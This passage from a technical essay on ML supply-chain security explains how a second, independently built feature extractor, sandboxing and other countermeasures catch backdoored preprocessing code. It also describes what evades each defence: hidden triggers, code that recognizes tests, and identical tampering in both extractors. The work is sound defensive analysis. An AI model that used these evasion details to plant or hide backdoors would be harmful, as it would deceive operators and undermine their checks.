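A second feature extractor, ψ, offers much stronger protection if it comes from different code and computes the same features as the uncompromised φ. The operator runs both extractors on every message and compares the results before the model processes them.

On ordinary messages, φ̃(x) = φ(x) = ψ(x), so the message passes the comparison. On a triggered message, the compromised extractor returns v\*. If v\* differs from the true features, it also differs from ψ(x), and the comparison fails. Otherwise, the attacker has changed nothing. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because the attacker supplies the triggered message. The comparison therefore works even when the trigger is a 300-bit pattern or a digital signature.

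In the toy filter, the compromised extractor might output 0, 0, 1 for a message containing "free" and "winner", while ψ outputs 1, 1, 0. The operator can't tell from the mismatch which extractor is wrong, but can hold the message for a person to read. With a third extractor, the operator could take a majority vote.

*Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) describes systems of this type, which give the same input to several variants of a program and release the output only if the variants behave alike. N-version programming, an older idea, uses separately written programs to protect against mistakes. Its known weakness is that different programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues found that AI coding agents do too. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs still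 cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of possible trios had no failures.

Mistakes that both extractors share matter less when the comparison is meant to catch an attacker. If both mishandle the same rare character, the comparison misses the error, but no attack has taken place. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) makes this argument for a similar method of finding backdoors in compilers. N-version programming depends on independent errors, whereas this method only has to find a program that somebody has built to behave differently. It fails if both compilers are wrong in the same way. To defeat the comparison of feature extractors, an attacker would have to compromise both and make them return the same false features.

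Comparing the two extractors can be better than using the second one alone, because the operator may not know which is trustworthy and the comparison forces an attacker to compromise both. The second extractor may also be too slow to use for everything.

### What a second extractor costs

The operator has to run the preprocessing twice, but the model, which usually takes most of the compute, runs only once. *Galapagos* (2024) lists other drawbacks of keeping several versions of a program, including extra maintenance, extra memory use and difficulty getting the versions to work together.

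An operator can save computing time by checking only a random sample of messages. By the same formula as for tests, a second extractor that checks 1% of messages has a 95% chance of detecting a campaign of 300 triggered messages. Sampling offers little protection against an attacker who needs to get only one message through.

The second drawback is false alarms from harmless mismatches. *TokTier* (2026) describes a Llama tokenizer that encodes "pipeline" as one token but produces two if it receives "pipe" and "line" separately. Both extractors should therefore receive the complete raw message. According to vLLM, different programs may also use slightly different chat templates for the same model. SysNoise found that popular image libraries decode the same file into slightly different pixel values.

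Allowing small differences reduces false alarms but also lets an attacker alter features slightly without being detected. If each feature of a linear model may differ by up to ε, the score can shift by as much as ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the toy filter that sum is 5.3, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow a shift of 0.53. Word counts and token IDs are whole numbers, so the operator can require them to match exactly.

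Finding a second extractor used to be easier. *Highly Available Blockchain Nodes With N-Version Design* (2023) recommends using existing implementations, and version 4 of transformers had two tokenizers for each model, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust. They sometimes disagreed, which caused subtle bugs, and Hugging Face needed a growing set of tests to keep them consistent. Version 5 has one implementation per model, preferably in Rust. This is sensible for the maintainers, but it removes a ready-made comparison. Coding agents can now write a second extractor cheaply. But if such extractors failed as often as Ron and colleagues' programs, their errors could make two of them disagree on up to 77 of every 100,000 messages.

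Those two tokenizers were not fully independent, because one hostile release of transformers could have changed both. Shared dependencies are the biggest weakness of this defence. If both extractors import a compromised tqdm in the same Python process, the hostile code can patch both. If both read the same altered tokenizer.json, they will produce the same wrong IDs. The second extractor needs its own process, its own short list of packages and its own verified copy of the vocabulary. The comparison should run in a third process that passes the features on to the model. Otherwise, a hostile library could send correct features to the comparison and different ones to the model.

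### What a sandbox can't stop

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, put Firefox's third-party media libraries into separate sandboxes, so a compromised library could no longer read the rest of the browser's memory or take control of the page.

Running preprocessing in a sandbox without network access or private files would have stopped all the malicious packages described earlier from stealing credentials, as long as their code ran only inside it. If tqdm and the tokenizer ran in separate sandboxes, a compromised tqdm could no longer patch the tokenizer.

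But the sandbox has to let the library return its results. Narayan and colleagues write that an attacker who compromised an image decoder "could at worst change how images display". That is a minor nuisance in a browser, but an image classifier uses those pixels as its features, so changing them is all the attacker needs to do.

Firefox checks what comes out of the sandbox. If a library returns the number of bytes it skipped, the browser must make sure that the number fits the available memory. Checks like this show that a value is safe to use, but not that it is correct. A count of 1 for the word "meeting" is valid even if it's wrong, and the only way to know that it's wrong is to count the words again.

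Monitors that watch for forbidden actions have the same limitation. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes one that runs model files and flags those that go beyond the expected limits of execution. Returning a wrong number does not exceed those limits, so the monitor would not flag a function for it.

A strict sandbox can still make altered features easier to find. If it blocks network access, hides the date, time zone and environment variables, and starts afresh for each message, the hostile code can react only to the message. It can't activate only on a certain day, detect whether it is being tested, or download new instructions.

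The overhead of sandboxing depends on the method. Firefox took 3% longer to load pages and used 25% more memory with one type of sandbox, and took 13% longer and used 18% more memory with another. The library that converts Markdown text in the Apache web server may be a closer comparison for a spam filter. With that library sandboxed, the server could handle 27% fewer requests, and the slowest requests took 4 milliseconds longer.

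### Which countermeasure catches what

The table includes pinning, signing and source comparison from the two previous sections.

| Countermeasure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Packages that change after the developer locks them | Packages that were already hostile; tokenizers and other data files |
| Signed container image | Changes to the image after signing | Hostile code added before signing; files outside the image |
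| Signed model folder | Later edits to weights, vocabulary or chat template | Files that were hostile when signed; code outside the folder |
| Comparison with public source | Hostile code that is only in the published package | Hostile code that a maintainer accepted into the source |
| Stored-feature tests | Changes to every input; triggers that occur in the tests | Rare triggers; code that recognizes a test; changes after the features |
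| End-to-end label tests | Changes that flip a test label, including changes after the model | Changes too small to flip a label; rare triggers; code that recognizes a test |
| Hash checks at load | Data files edited on the server or in a cache | Changes in memory; files that were already hostile |
| Token ID logs | Altered IDs and added instructions, once somebody looks | Nothing is blocked in advance |
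| Feature monitoring | Changes to every input; some common triggers | Rare triggers; features borrowed from ordinary messages |
| Second extractor | Any altered features on the inputs it checks | Identical tampering in both extractors; changes after the comparison |
| Sandbox | Theft, downloads and patching of other code | False features |
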